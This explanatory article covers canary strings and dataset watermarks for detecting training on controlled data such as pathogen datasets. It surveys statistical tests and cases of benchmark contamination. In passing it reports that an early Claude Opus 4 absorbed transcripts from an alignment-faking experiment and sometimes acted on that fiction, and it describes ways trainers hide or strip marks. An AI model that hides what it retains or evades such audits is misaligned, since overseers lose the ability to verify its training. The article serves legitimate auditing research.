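# Marking controlled training data with canary strings and dataset watermarks

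## What marking a dataset is meant to show

Marking a dataset means altering it before release so that its owner can later detect whether someone has trained an AI model on it. The alteration, called a mark, may be a canary string, a unique and meaningless sequence of characters placed in the documents. It may also be a dataset watermark, a pattern of small changes that the owner chooses at random with a secret key and later tests for statistically in the finished model. Both can help protect a controlled corpus, a dataset whose use in training is restricted by law, contract or agreement.

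Suppose a public health institute shares laboratory data on dangerous viruses with forty approved research groups, each of which signs an agreement not to train AI models on the data. Two years later, a company publishes a biological model that does unusually well on questions about those viruses. The institute (the data holder) wants to know whether the company (the trainer) used its data. The company says it worked from public sources. The model's performance isn't enough to show whether that is true, because public sources might have been enough to produce it.

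### What a model keeps of its training data

A training corpus is the material a model learns from. Software first splits it into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. Tokens are words or pieces of words in ordinary text, and single letters of DNA in some genome models. The largest version of one such model, Evo 2, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters, according to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026).

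During training, the model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve similar predictions. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output, and a trained model is little more than these numbers and the code that runs them. Each document's effect is therefore a tiny adjustment spread over a great many weights and combined with the adjustments from all the other documents, with no record of which document caused which change. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared many times in its training data, but if the passage is on a hundred websites, the reproduction doesn't show which of them were in the training data.

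A mark avoids this difficulty because the data holder makes it up. Anyone can measure the same property of a virus, but a random choice between two equally good ways of writing a record exists only in the copies that carry it. If the company's model leans towards the institute's choices over the alternatives the institute could just as well have chosen, neither coincidence nor independent research explains the result well. Researchers call marked data radioactive when a model trained on it carries a measurable trace of this sort.

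In *SoK*, a survey of 27 papers on dataset auditing, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call marking methods intrusive because the owner changes the data. Non-intrusive methods leave the data unchanged, but most need an auxiliary dataset for comparison. That is awkward for the institute, which would have to find data that match its own in every respect except that the company never trained on them. Most of the surveyed work concerns image classifiers, and Du and colleagues note that researchers have mainly reported accuracy, while a legal dispute calls for formal guarantees.

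### Exclusion, proof and tracing

People mark data to let a willing trainer exclude it, to prove that a trainer used it, and to trace which copy leaked.

To have data excluded from training, the data holder puts the same string in every file and publishes the string. The trainer then runs a filter that drops any document containing it. This depends on the trainer's willingness to filter, as with the public canary strings that already label some AI test questions. In biology, some developers have voluntarily left virology data out of training, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that these developers are making their best guess, because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data carry meaningful risk. If files contained a string, developers would at least not have to guess about those files.

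A data holder needs proof of use when a trainer denies using the data or stays silent. A public string helps little in this case, because a trainer with something to hide can delete it and keep the data. The data holder instead inserts a mark that only the holder can recognise, keeps the key secret, and later tests the model or gives the key to an inspector to test it. The trainer only has to provide access to the model, willingly or not. Open access lets the inspector see the model's token probabilities or weights, while closed access is limited to its generated text. Most methods in the survey by Du and colleagues query the model from outside.

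Tracing is meant to identify who leaked the data. The institute gives each of its forty recipients a differently marked copy and records who received which. When a copy turns up on a file-sharing site, the institute reads the mark and looks up the name, without having to test a model. The institute can also try to read the mark from a suspect model, but it then has to compare the model with forty marks, which makes a chance match more likely than if it checked only one. Insiders are a realistic worry. Du and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which more than a quarter of respondents admitted to taking data with them when they left a job.

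### The Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes making marks a routine part of securing dangerous biological data. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. The idea came out of a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, where more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), reports the same endorsement.

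The case for controlling data rests on a few experiments with biological models. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2 did poorly on similar tasks after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Researchers who co-wrote the BDL paper then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses and recovered part of the missing ability.

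| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access | Technical methods added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed | Audit logs, anomaly detection, download limits, risk scoring, logging of stated intent |
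| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families able to cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users | Watermarking, hardware keys, anomaly detection across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses | Sophisticated honeytokens, trusted research environments, confidential computing, behavioural biometrics, real-time risk scoring |
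| BDL-4 | Enhanced traits, beyond those of known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Provenance recording, facial recognition, joint model training across institutions |

Each level keeps the methods of the levels below it, so watermarking applies at BDL-2 and above. Honeytokens are decoy records that set off an alarm when anyone opens them. A good one looks like real research data but contains a subtle biological impossibility. A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility where approved users bring their code and only checked results can leave.

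Bloomfield and colleagues write that keeping a watermark intact through edits, DNA synthesis or laboratory work is technically challenging at present. They want marks that nobody can erase and that are hard to plant in someone else's data or model as a false flag to incriminate them. The marks must also not reduce the quality of the data.

The requirement on quality is probably harder to meet in biology than in prose, because a measurement can't be reworded without loss as a sentence can. The genetic code is one of the few places that allow such changes. Several three-letter groups of DNA stand for the same building block of a protein, so a data holder can swap one for another and leave the protein unchanged. Even that swap alters the sequence that a genome model is supposed to learn from. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review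 related watermarks for AI-generated sequences and list robustness, false positives and the preservation of biological function as unresolved. The results so far are computational and have not been validated by experiment.

Bloomfield and colleagues present watermarking as a way to trace leaked or misused data to their source, and honeytokens as a way to catch an intruder. Only training experiments can show whether either would leave a trace in a model. The framework also covers only newly created data, so data already in open databases would stay there, unmarked. Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers hypotheses, and say they would have to revise them if models turned out to learn dangerous traits from sequences without laboratory measurements of function. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

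No government or research funder was known to have adopted the framework by early October 2026. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) still discussed it as a proposal in March. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cited the BDL paper and found that the United States had no government-wide framework for judging the risks of dual-use biological training data, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. They recommended building on the tiered access that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, already applies to a database of human genetic data.

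As far as the public record shows, an institute that marks its data today would be doing so on its own initiative. Official activity has instead addressed related issues. A draft NIH policy on controlled access (2025) centres on data about human participants and predates the February papers. In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation that would designate biological data a strategic national resource. In July, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for certain dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that, under the same policy, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

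### How to read a test result

A test for a mark yields a probability, and interpreting it requires four statistical terms. A schoolteacher suspects that a pupil has been photographing the answer sheet in her desk. She adds ten nonsense questions to the next test, each with two options, and tosses a coin for each to decide which option the sheet lists as correct. A pupil who hasn't seen the sheet can match these answers only by luck, however clever he is.

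The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here that the pupil's answers have nothing to do with the tosses. Suppose he matches the sheet on nine questions out of ten. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 11 of these would give him nine or more matches. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. This is different from the probability that the pupil is innocent, which also depends on how good the teacher's grounds for suspicion were before the test.

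If the teacher decides in advance to accuse anyone with nine or more matches, she will accuse about 1.1% of the pupils who never saw the sheet. This is her *false-positive rate*. The *power* of her test is the probability that it catches a pupil who did see the sheet. If such a pupil remembers imperfectly and matches each toss with a probability of 80%, he gets at least nine matches only 38% of the time, so the test misses most of the pupils who saw the sheet. With forty nonsense questions and a threshold of 28 matches, the false-positive rate drops to 0.8% and the power rises to 96%.

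In a dataset test, the key replaces the coin tosses and the model replaces the pupil. The null hypothesis is that the model's behaviour is independent of the key. A false positive occurs when the test flags a model that was never exposed to the mark, and power is the probability that it flags a model trained on marked copies. As with the ten questions, a test can have a very low false-positive rate and still have little power.

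### Copies, content and knowledge

If the institute runs its test and gets a p-value of one in a million, it can make a strong claim that the company's model was trained on marked copies. But it can't tell from the p-value alone whether the company took them knowingly or got them from someone else's leak.

A model trained on the marks was usually trained on the *content* too, because the marks sit inside the data. But a canary string can also be copied without the data. If someone quotes it on a web page, a model may learn the string without seeing any of the measurements. Failing to detect the marks is even weaker evidence that the content was absent. The company may have trained on an unmarked copy of the same measurements, made before the institute began marking or cleaned by a middleman, and the test would not detect it.

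The contents of a training corpus are only partial evidence of what knowledge a model has. A model may train on a document and retain almost nothing useful from it. It may also gain the same knowledge in another way, so a negative test for marks is no evidence that the knowledge is absent. Chan and colleagues describe adversarial tests in which ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed the sensitive sequences from its training data. A test for marks on those sequences would have correctly come back negative, even though the model could still produce the proteins.

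The claim the institute needs to prove depends on its complaint. To show that someone broke the agreement, it has to establish that the company used marked copies and then find out how the company got them. If it fears that the model could help someone cause an outbreak, it has to test the model's abilities directly, whatever the marks show.

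## Public canary strings and how developers have treated them

The simplest mark is a canary string that the data holder makes public. Most experience with these strings comes from benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI models. Benchmark writers have a milder form of the institute's problem. They publish their questions so that others can check and reuse them, but a model trained on the questions can then score well from memory. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

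### How a public string works

A dataset's creator generates a globally unique identifier (GUID), a sequence of 32 digits and letters. A randomly generated GUID has about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so nobody will generate the same one by accident. The creator puts the GUID in every file, next to a sentence asking developers not to train on any document that contains it. Willing developers can then filter out those files, and anyone else can test a finished model by giving it the opening words of the notice and asking it to continue. If the model completes the GUID correctly, the notice was probably in its training data.

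*BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, recommends putting the string in the main public code and in every public file of prompts or data. Each file needs the string because a filter may examine each document separately. If the institute put its string only in an introductory file, such a filter would drop the introduction and keep the virus measurements.

*BetterBench* also offers the alternative of encrypting the test files and publishing the key. People can still open the files, but a program that collects web pages for training will pick up only unreadable text. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some of these programs unpack compressed files automatically.

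It is best to discuss a real canary string without quoting it, so none appears here. Developers who filter for the string may drop a page that quotes it. If they don't, models have another chance to learn the string from a page that contains none of the protected data.

### The BIG-bench string

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) is a large collection of tasks for language models from 2022. Its creators put a canary GUID in each task so that people could detect whether a model had trained on them, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The online essay *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says that discussions of the benchmark were meant to include the string too.

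Many later benchmarks used the BIG-bench string with extra characters added. A developer who filtered for the original string would then also drop the new benchmark, even without having heard of it. The string also appeared in blog posts about AI evaluations.

The canary string didn't keep BIG-bench out of training data. In 2023, OpenAI reported that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training set by mistake, so it left BIG-bench out of the model's evaluation. In October 2024, the blog note *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* relayed the results of a test in which GPT-4's base version (the model before its training as a chat assistant) reproduced the string. The base version also recited long passages of code from four of the 19 tasks that the tester tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, also reproduced the string.

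*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds three models to the list: Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. By then the string had been public for more than three years, so developers had plenty of time to start filtering for it.

### Filtering by string or by content

Google has chosen to search its training data for the contents of benchmarks instead of the canary string. Dave Orr, a Google researcher, confirmed this, according to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of Gemini 3 Pro.

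*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls Google's search for benchmark text weaker than filtering by canary string, because the search covers only the benchmarks that Google has thought of. It might also miss a model's written reasoning about a test question, or a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a question on hummingbirds. A commenter on the essay who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini argued that Google's method is stronger, because it is designed to catch any page that includes a benchmark question, even if the page has no canary string. That should include the ornithologists' discussion. The commenter would still have used both methods.

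Searching by both content and canary string seems right, because a content search misses benchmarks that aren't on the developer's list, and a string search misses any copy without the string. Searching for one more string takes a developer very little effort.

Anthropic does use both, but in May 2025 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had still trained on about 150,000 transcripts from one of the company's own published experiments. The experiment had placed a model in a fictional situation in which Anthropic was working with a chicken producer called Jones Foods and wanted the model to play down animal welfare. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes answered as though the fiction were true.

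Anthropic added training data that removed most of this behaviour, but concluded that it could no longer rely on that model's results in tests related to the experiment. It also began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. A public string is most likely to work in a case like this, because the company that attaches it can also filter its training data for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that came out with the model, describes three kinds of filter:

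- An exact-match filter drops documents that contain five or more question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- An approximate filter, meant for longer tests, compares runs of 20 consecutive tokens and drops a document if more than 40% of them overlap with a benchmark.
- A string filter drops documents, or collections of associated documents, that carry the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

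A long page that quotes only four questions with their answers could pass the first two filters, and a canary string on the page would then be the only way to detect it.

It is therefore puzzling that Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* concludes that outsiders can't work out from Anthropic's public statements how the string got into the training data. A copy may have had a line break or a stray space in the middle, which a search for the exact characters would miss, or the string may have arrived with data that never went through the filter.

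Anthropic acknowledges that some benchmark documents stayed in the training data because their formatting had changed. These included reworded questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, along with official solutions and model-written answers. In one example, the model's working led to two numbers that add up to 60,671, but it gave their sum as 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. It asked people who publish tests, or models' responses to them, to attach canary strings.

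In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 referred readers back to this description and warned that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME. The training-data paragraph in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions deduplication and classification but not canary strings, and the card's table of contents has no heading for removing benchmarks. This is not enough evidence to tell whether Anthropic has changed its practice.

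Outsiders depend on such statements because most developers don't let them inspect the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* examined 30 language models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough for others to judge how much the training data overlapped with the tests.

### What a completion test can show

If the company's model is given the opening words of the institute's notice and produces the right characters, it can't have guessed them, because there are 5 × 10^36 possibilities. The tester still has to make sure that the model didn't look them up. When someone tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce the BIG-bench string, Meta's own chat site ran a web search for the answer. They had to switch to another site, where the model produced the string.

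If the model had no access to a search tool, the string was almost certainly in its training data. The virus measurements may not have been, since the model could have learned the string from a page that only quoted it. This problem is much worse for the BIG-bench string because so many people have reused it. A model that recites it may have learned it from BIG-bench, from a later benchmark that extended the string, or from a blog post that contains no test questions. To check for one of the later benchmarks, a tester has to see whether the model can also recite the characters added for that benchmark.

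*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) calls the unexpected appearance of a canary string a strong sign that a model has memorised parts of its training data. This is true of the string itself, but to show that the model also saw the protected content, a tester needs further evidence, such as the passages of task code that GPT-4's base version could recite.

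A failed completion is harder to interpret, because a model that can't supply the string may still have trained on every file. Whether a model learns the string depends heavily on how often it is repeated. The BIG-bench string appears on many pages, so a model has many chances to learn it. The institute's string would appear mainly in the institute's own files, and corpus deduplication could leave only a few copies.

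A chat model may also have learned the string even if it doesn't produce it on request. Llama 3.1 first answered that it had no specific knowledge of the BIG-bench string, then supplied it when the tester asked again. Similarly, Anthropic found that a prompt that had led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to bring up Jones Foods no longer did so in the final version. But when researchers applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal state in words, its descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the model had kept information it no longer stated.

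Finally, the string may have disappeared before training while the content stayed. A trainer can delete it on purpose, but ordinary processing can also remove it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports an accident that shows how. The developers set out to paraphrase questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, which their software selected by name. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes as a single portion labelled "train" by default, although all of it is meant for testing. The software therefore included the whole test, and the resulting dataset contained paraphrases of its questions in English and in machine-translated German.

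Paraphrasing of this kind produces new text, which would not be expected to contain a canary string from the original file's header. The developers noticed nothing unusual when they monitored the model's benchmark scores during training. They learned of the mistake because they had published the dataset and outsiders read it. If they had kept the data private, outsiders could only have tested the model, and its failure to complete a canary string would not have ruled out the mistake.

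### Public strings on controlled data

The institute still has a good reason to put a public string in its files. Google can search for benchmark questions because it has access to them, but a developer who wants to keep dangerous virus data out of a model can't search for measurements it isn't allowed to have. The institute could give developers coded fingerprints of its files for comparison, but that takes more cooperation than publishing a string, which any developer can search for without seeing the data.

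But the string is only a label, and it can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. Google knew about the BIG-bench string but preferred another method. Anthropic filtered for it and still released a model that can reproduce it.

A public string also makes poor evidence in a dispute, because the test has no stated error rate. To interpret a positive result, the institute would have to know how often models complete the string without having seen the measurements, which depends on how many other pages quote the string. It would also need to know how often models that did train on the files fail to complete the string before it could interpret a negative result. The informal tests of the BIG-bench string don't provide either rate. Testers chose their own wording and could retry after a failure. With one small model, GPT-4o mini, success seemed to depend on whether the tester capitalised the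 benchmark's name correctly. To calculate a false-positive rate in advance, the institute would have to draw its marks at random and keep them secret until the test.

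## Inserting secret strings and invented facts

The idea of testing a model for random secrets comes from privacy research, where developers wanted to know how much their own models memorise.

### Exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a sentence containing a random nine-digit number to a model's training data. After training, they fed the model the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers in turn and recorded the probability it assigned to each version. This kind of test works in reading mode: the tester scores the model's next-token predictions on a given text instead of letting it write freely.

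The true number ranked first. A simple completion test could have missed it, because the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, while the true number began with 2.

Carlini and colleagues express such a result as *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the institute draws a code from 1,024 possibilities and the model ranks it fourth. The exposure is 10 − 2 = 8. First place would give the maximum of 10, and 512th place, in the middle of the ranking, would give 1. An exposure of 8 means four codes in 1,024, or one in 256, rank at least as high as the true one. The p-value is also one in 256, because the institute drew the code at random.

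The number of copies a model needs to memorise a secret depends on how much other text is in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues trained a translation model on 100,000 sentence pairs, it fully memorised a secret that appeared four times. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's model for suggesting how to finish an email, which was trained on billions of word sequences. A phrase of random words inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

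Researchers still use the exposure formula. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) combines it with completion tests, because exposure can detect a slight rise in a code's likelihood even when the model never writes the code.

Others have looked for secrets that models memorise more easily. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a single token at the end of an ordinary passage as the secret. The researchers compared random tokens, rare tokens, tokens that seldom follow the one before them, and new tokens that they added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else. They fine-tuned ten existing models, training them further on a small dataset. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the test caught 49.6% of the new tokens at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 4.2% of the random ones.

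The institute can't add tokens to a company's vocabulary, so its best option among these is the unlikely pair of tokens, which the test caught 19.2% of the time. Even that figure comes from fine-tuning that scored the model only on predicting the secret token. When the model had to predict the whole passage, as in ordinary pretraining, the rate fell to 10% for unlikely pairs and 0.8% for random tokens, no better than chance. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) automates the search for good canaries by having a language model write them at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often.

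### Random strings and lookalike letters

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a test designed for data holders who, unlike developers auditing their own models, don't control the training.

The holder of a document collection adds the same random string to the end of every document before releasing it. Later, the holder measures a model's loss on that string and on many other strings generated by the same random process. Loss is high when the model predicts the tokens badly. If the loss on the true string is far below the rest, the model has probably trained on the collection. Wei and colleagues report the gap as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the true string's loss and the average of the others. They treat −2 as roughly the 5% significance threshold and −4 as strong enough for most cases involving many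 tests.

Their other mark replaces letters with lookalikes. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains letters that look identical but have different numbers, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". Wei and colleagues list 28 such swaps. In the global version, the key determines for each letter whether to swap it everywhere. In the word-level version, the key determines the swaps separately for each word in the vocabulary. Readers can't see the swaps, but they change how software splits the text into tokens. The word "have" is normally one token for GPT-2, but it becomes three or four with swapped letters.

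Wei and colleagues trained small models with 70 million weights on 100 million tokens of text. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the true string, but marking more than about 200 helped little. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because the loss is averaged over the string's tokens and an average over more tokens varies less by chance. The word-level swaps were stronger than the global ones and about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters.

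Lookalike marks can also interfere with each other. When several holders marked their own documents with different keys, all their marks became weaker. Most words have only a few possible altered spellings, so the model had already trained on many of the spellings used for comparison. Random strings didn't have this problem because there are too many possible strings for the model to have trained on many of them. The institute would have to consider this if it gave each of its forty recipients a different lookalike mark and a company trained on several of the copies.

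Wei and colleagues found that the marks weakened with more training data and strengthened with a larger model. They put an 80-character string in 256 documents and varied the amount of unmarked text. As they added more of it, a 70-million-parameter model's loss on the string rose, while a 410-million-parameter model's loss hardly changed. The mark stayed strong when they enlarged both the model and the dataset, up to sixfold.

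Training a very large model was too expensive, so Wei and colleagues looked for marks that already existed in one. Programmers often post hashes, random-looking strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. The training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, included many hashes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. That data is searchable, so they could count how often each hash occurred and compare BLOOM's loss on it with the loss on random sequences of the same length.

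Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Length also mattered. Some 128-character hashes had z-scores below −10 after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences, and both were repeated many times within a single document. A data holder should therefore spread the copies over many files.

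Ninety files is a modest number for an institute with a large collection, but the figure comes from an observational study of one model. "Reliably" here means passing the 5% threshold, which is too lenient for an accusation. The 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM memorised only the most frequent hashes.

### Copyright traps

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, 2024) tested a similar mark in a much less favourable setting. They worked with the team building CroissantLLM, an English and French model with only 1.3 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens. On this model, existing methods for detecting whether an unmarked book was in the training data did barely better than guessing.

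The traps were sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens that another language model had generated, ranging from plausible to very strange. The researchers inserted a different trap into each book, repeating it between one and 1,000 times at random points. The training run went through the books twice. Afterwards, the researchers compared CroissantLLM's loss on the traps with its loss on similar sequences that they had kept out of training. To adjust for how hard each sequence was to predict, they divided CroissantLLM's loss by another model's loss on the same sequence.

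They report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen trap from the training data above a randomly chosen sequence from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

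Only long traps with very many copies worked. The strangest traps did best, with an AUC of about 0.8 at the longest length and highest number of copies, compared with about 0.65 for the most ordinary. Storing the model's weights at much lower precision, as people do to run a model on a small device, reduced the best result only from 0.748 to 0.697.

The most detectable trap would roughly double the length of an average book in the experiment, because a thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens and the average book had 98,000. Meeus and colleagues accept that this is impractical for a novelist. They suggest that online publishers hide traps in parts of a web page that browsers don't display, and they confirmed that a standard web crawler collected one. The test is still poor evidence about any one book, because an AUC of 0.748 means that when it compares a book whose trap was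 in the training data with one whose trap wasn't, it ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

BLOOM needed far fewer copies than CroissantLLM. The scaling experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest this is because BLOOM has about 135 times as many weights and trained on roughly an eighth as many tokens. Meeus and colleagues also put all the copies of a trap in one book, which may have wasted some of them, as with the hashes repeated within one document. A later paper, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), replaces the identical copies with slightly varied ones, which software that removes repeated text is less likely to catch.

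### Invented facts

A random string looks out of place, and testing for it requires token probabilities. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid both problems by inventing a fact and describing it in ordinary prose.

Their main example is a dish called Heritage Pie. One language model proposed the name and listed plausible countries, proteins, vegetables and fruits. A random draw from each list made it an Argentine pie with pheasant, okra and papaya. Another language model then wrote passages about the pie, each worded differently but with the same four attributes. Software that looks for repeated text therefore finds little to remove, but a model trained on the passages is still trained on the same fact many times.

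When the tester can see token probabilities, the test resembles the one for random strings. The tester compares the model's loss on the true statement about the pie with its loss on 1,000 versions that name other countries or ingredients. Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on 100 million tokens, and the mark passed the 5% threshold once they had added 256 passages, less than 0.1% of the text. Giving the pie more attributes made the mark stronger. Varying the wording weakened it, but only slightly when there were many passages. Placing the passages inside other documents instead of on their own made little difference.

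If a chat model returns only text, the tester can ask it questions. Cui and colleagues took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 passages about the pie. They then fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions, asked it about each of the pie's attributes 100 times, and counted the answers that contained the right word.

The model gave the right attribute 76.5% of the time. To estimate chance performance, Cui and colleagues graded the same answers against random combinations of attributes. The true combination scored 15.78 standard deviations above the average of the random ones.

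The z-score makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers' prompt asked for 50 candidates per attribute, so four attributes allow 6.25 million combinations. Since any of these could have been the true one, the p-value can't be lower than one in 6.25 million, however well the model answers. A p-value that low is still strong evidence, and a holder who wants more can add attributes.

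The more serious limitation is that the passages made up about half a percent of the extra text added near the end of the model's training. In a full training run, the same 1,000 passages would make up a far smaller share of the text. Cui and colleagues say that neither this experiment nor their small models fully reproduce the training of a large model from scratch.

### Secret prompts and responses

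A company can try to hide memorised marks by preventing its model from repeating passages from the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) get around this with a mark that is detected by testing for content that never appears in the data.

The holder draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten tokens, and publishes neither. Training on this pair would push a model's weights in a particular direction, which the holder can calculate using a similar model. A program then starts with other random tokens and adjusts them step by step to produce passages that would push the weights in nearly the same direction. These passages share no sequence of words with the secret prompt and response, but a model trained on them becomes more likely to give the secret response to the secret prompt.

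Bouaziz and colleagues made 64 passages for each secret and scattered copies of them through billions of tokens of ordinary text, where they made up less than 0.005% of the total. To test a finished model, the holder enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly drawn token has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among those 20.

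A model with 360 million weights scored four hits on four secrets of one token each, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the null hypothesis. With four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value for a model with 1.4 billion weights was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not noticeably drop. Model size again made a large difference. In one comparison, the smallest model, with 135 million weights, had 20% of the response tokens in its top 20 predictions, while the largest had all of them. Further training on a billion unmarked tokens did not change either figure.

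Models still learned the secret prompt and response better when these were put directly into the training data, so concealing them weakens the mark. The concealment is also only partial, because the passages are gibberish that a quality filter can remove. The holder also has to know how the trainer's software splits text into tokens. When Bouaziz and colleagues used a different tokenizer for the trained model, 59% of the response tokens were still among the model's top 20 predictions, but the p-value calculation was no longer valid.

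### Which marks suit scientific data

Another method, described in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), tries to leave the visible text unchanged. It hides a cue and a reply in the documents, both made of invisible characters. The tester later puts the cue in a prompt and checks whether the model produces the reply. Single invisible characters gave weak results, so the method groups them into short clusters.

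| Mark | Visibility | Damage to the data | Access the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Obvious unless the holder hides it | Adds meaningless text, leaves the original intact | Token probabilities |
| Lookalike letters | Invisible to readers, easy for software to find | Changes the spelling of most words | Token probabilities |
| Copyright trap | Obvious unless the holder hides it | Adds up to 1,000 passages per book | Token probabilities |
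| Invented facts | Reads like ordinary text | Adds false statements | Generated text |
| Secret prompt and response | Gibberish that filters can catch | Adds meaningless passages | The 20 likeliest tokens at each step |
| Invisible cue and reply | Invisible to readers, easy for software to find | Adds invisible characters | Generated text |

Invented facts do well on visibility and access, but they are unacceptable in any dataset whose users treat each record as an observation. Examples include clinical trial results, toxicity tables, reference genomes and the institute's virus measurements. An invented drug dose could injure a patient, and an invented measurement of how easily a virus spreads would distort every average that included it, while another laboratory might spend months trying to reproduce it.

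Cui and colleagues acknowledge the concern about data quality, but say a website can hide the passages from ordinary visitors so that only unauthorised scrapers collect them. This doesn't work for the institute, because its approved researchers download the same files that someone might leak. The institute also can't tell them which records are false, because any of the forty groups could then delete those records before passing on the data.

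Random sequences cause the same problem when the data are also sequences. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) inserts random DNA up to 20 times into training data that include *E. coli* and yeast. This is harmless when developers audit their own models on a private copy, but random DNA in a shared reference database would give users false information about an organism.

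Replacing letters with lookalikes doesn't change the facts in a dataset, but it can still break an analysis. A search for the human gene ACE2 won't find a record in which the A is a Greek letter, and software that compares DNA sequences may reject a file that contains lookalikes. Invisible characters can cause similar errors.

An inserted mark is therefore safest in text that no analysis depends on. The institute could put a long random string in the comments field of each record, or use random strings as record numbers, which are arbitrary anyway. But a company that wants only the sequences and measurements will probably discard those fields, and the mark with them, before training.

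## Spreading a statistical mark through the whole dataset

A data holder can mark a whole dataset by changing every item slightly instead of adding new ones. A company can't easily throw this mark away, because it is in the images, sentences or sequences the company wants to train on. No single change proves anything, but together the changes can leave a trace in a model. Researchers first did this with images, and that work introduced the word "radioactive" for training data.

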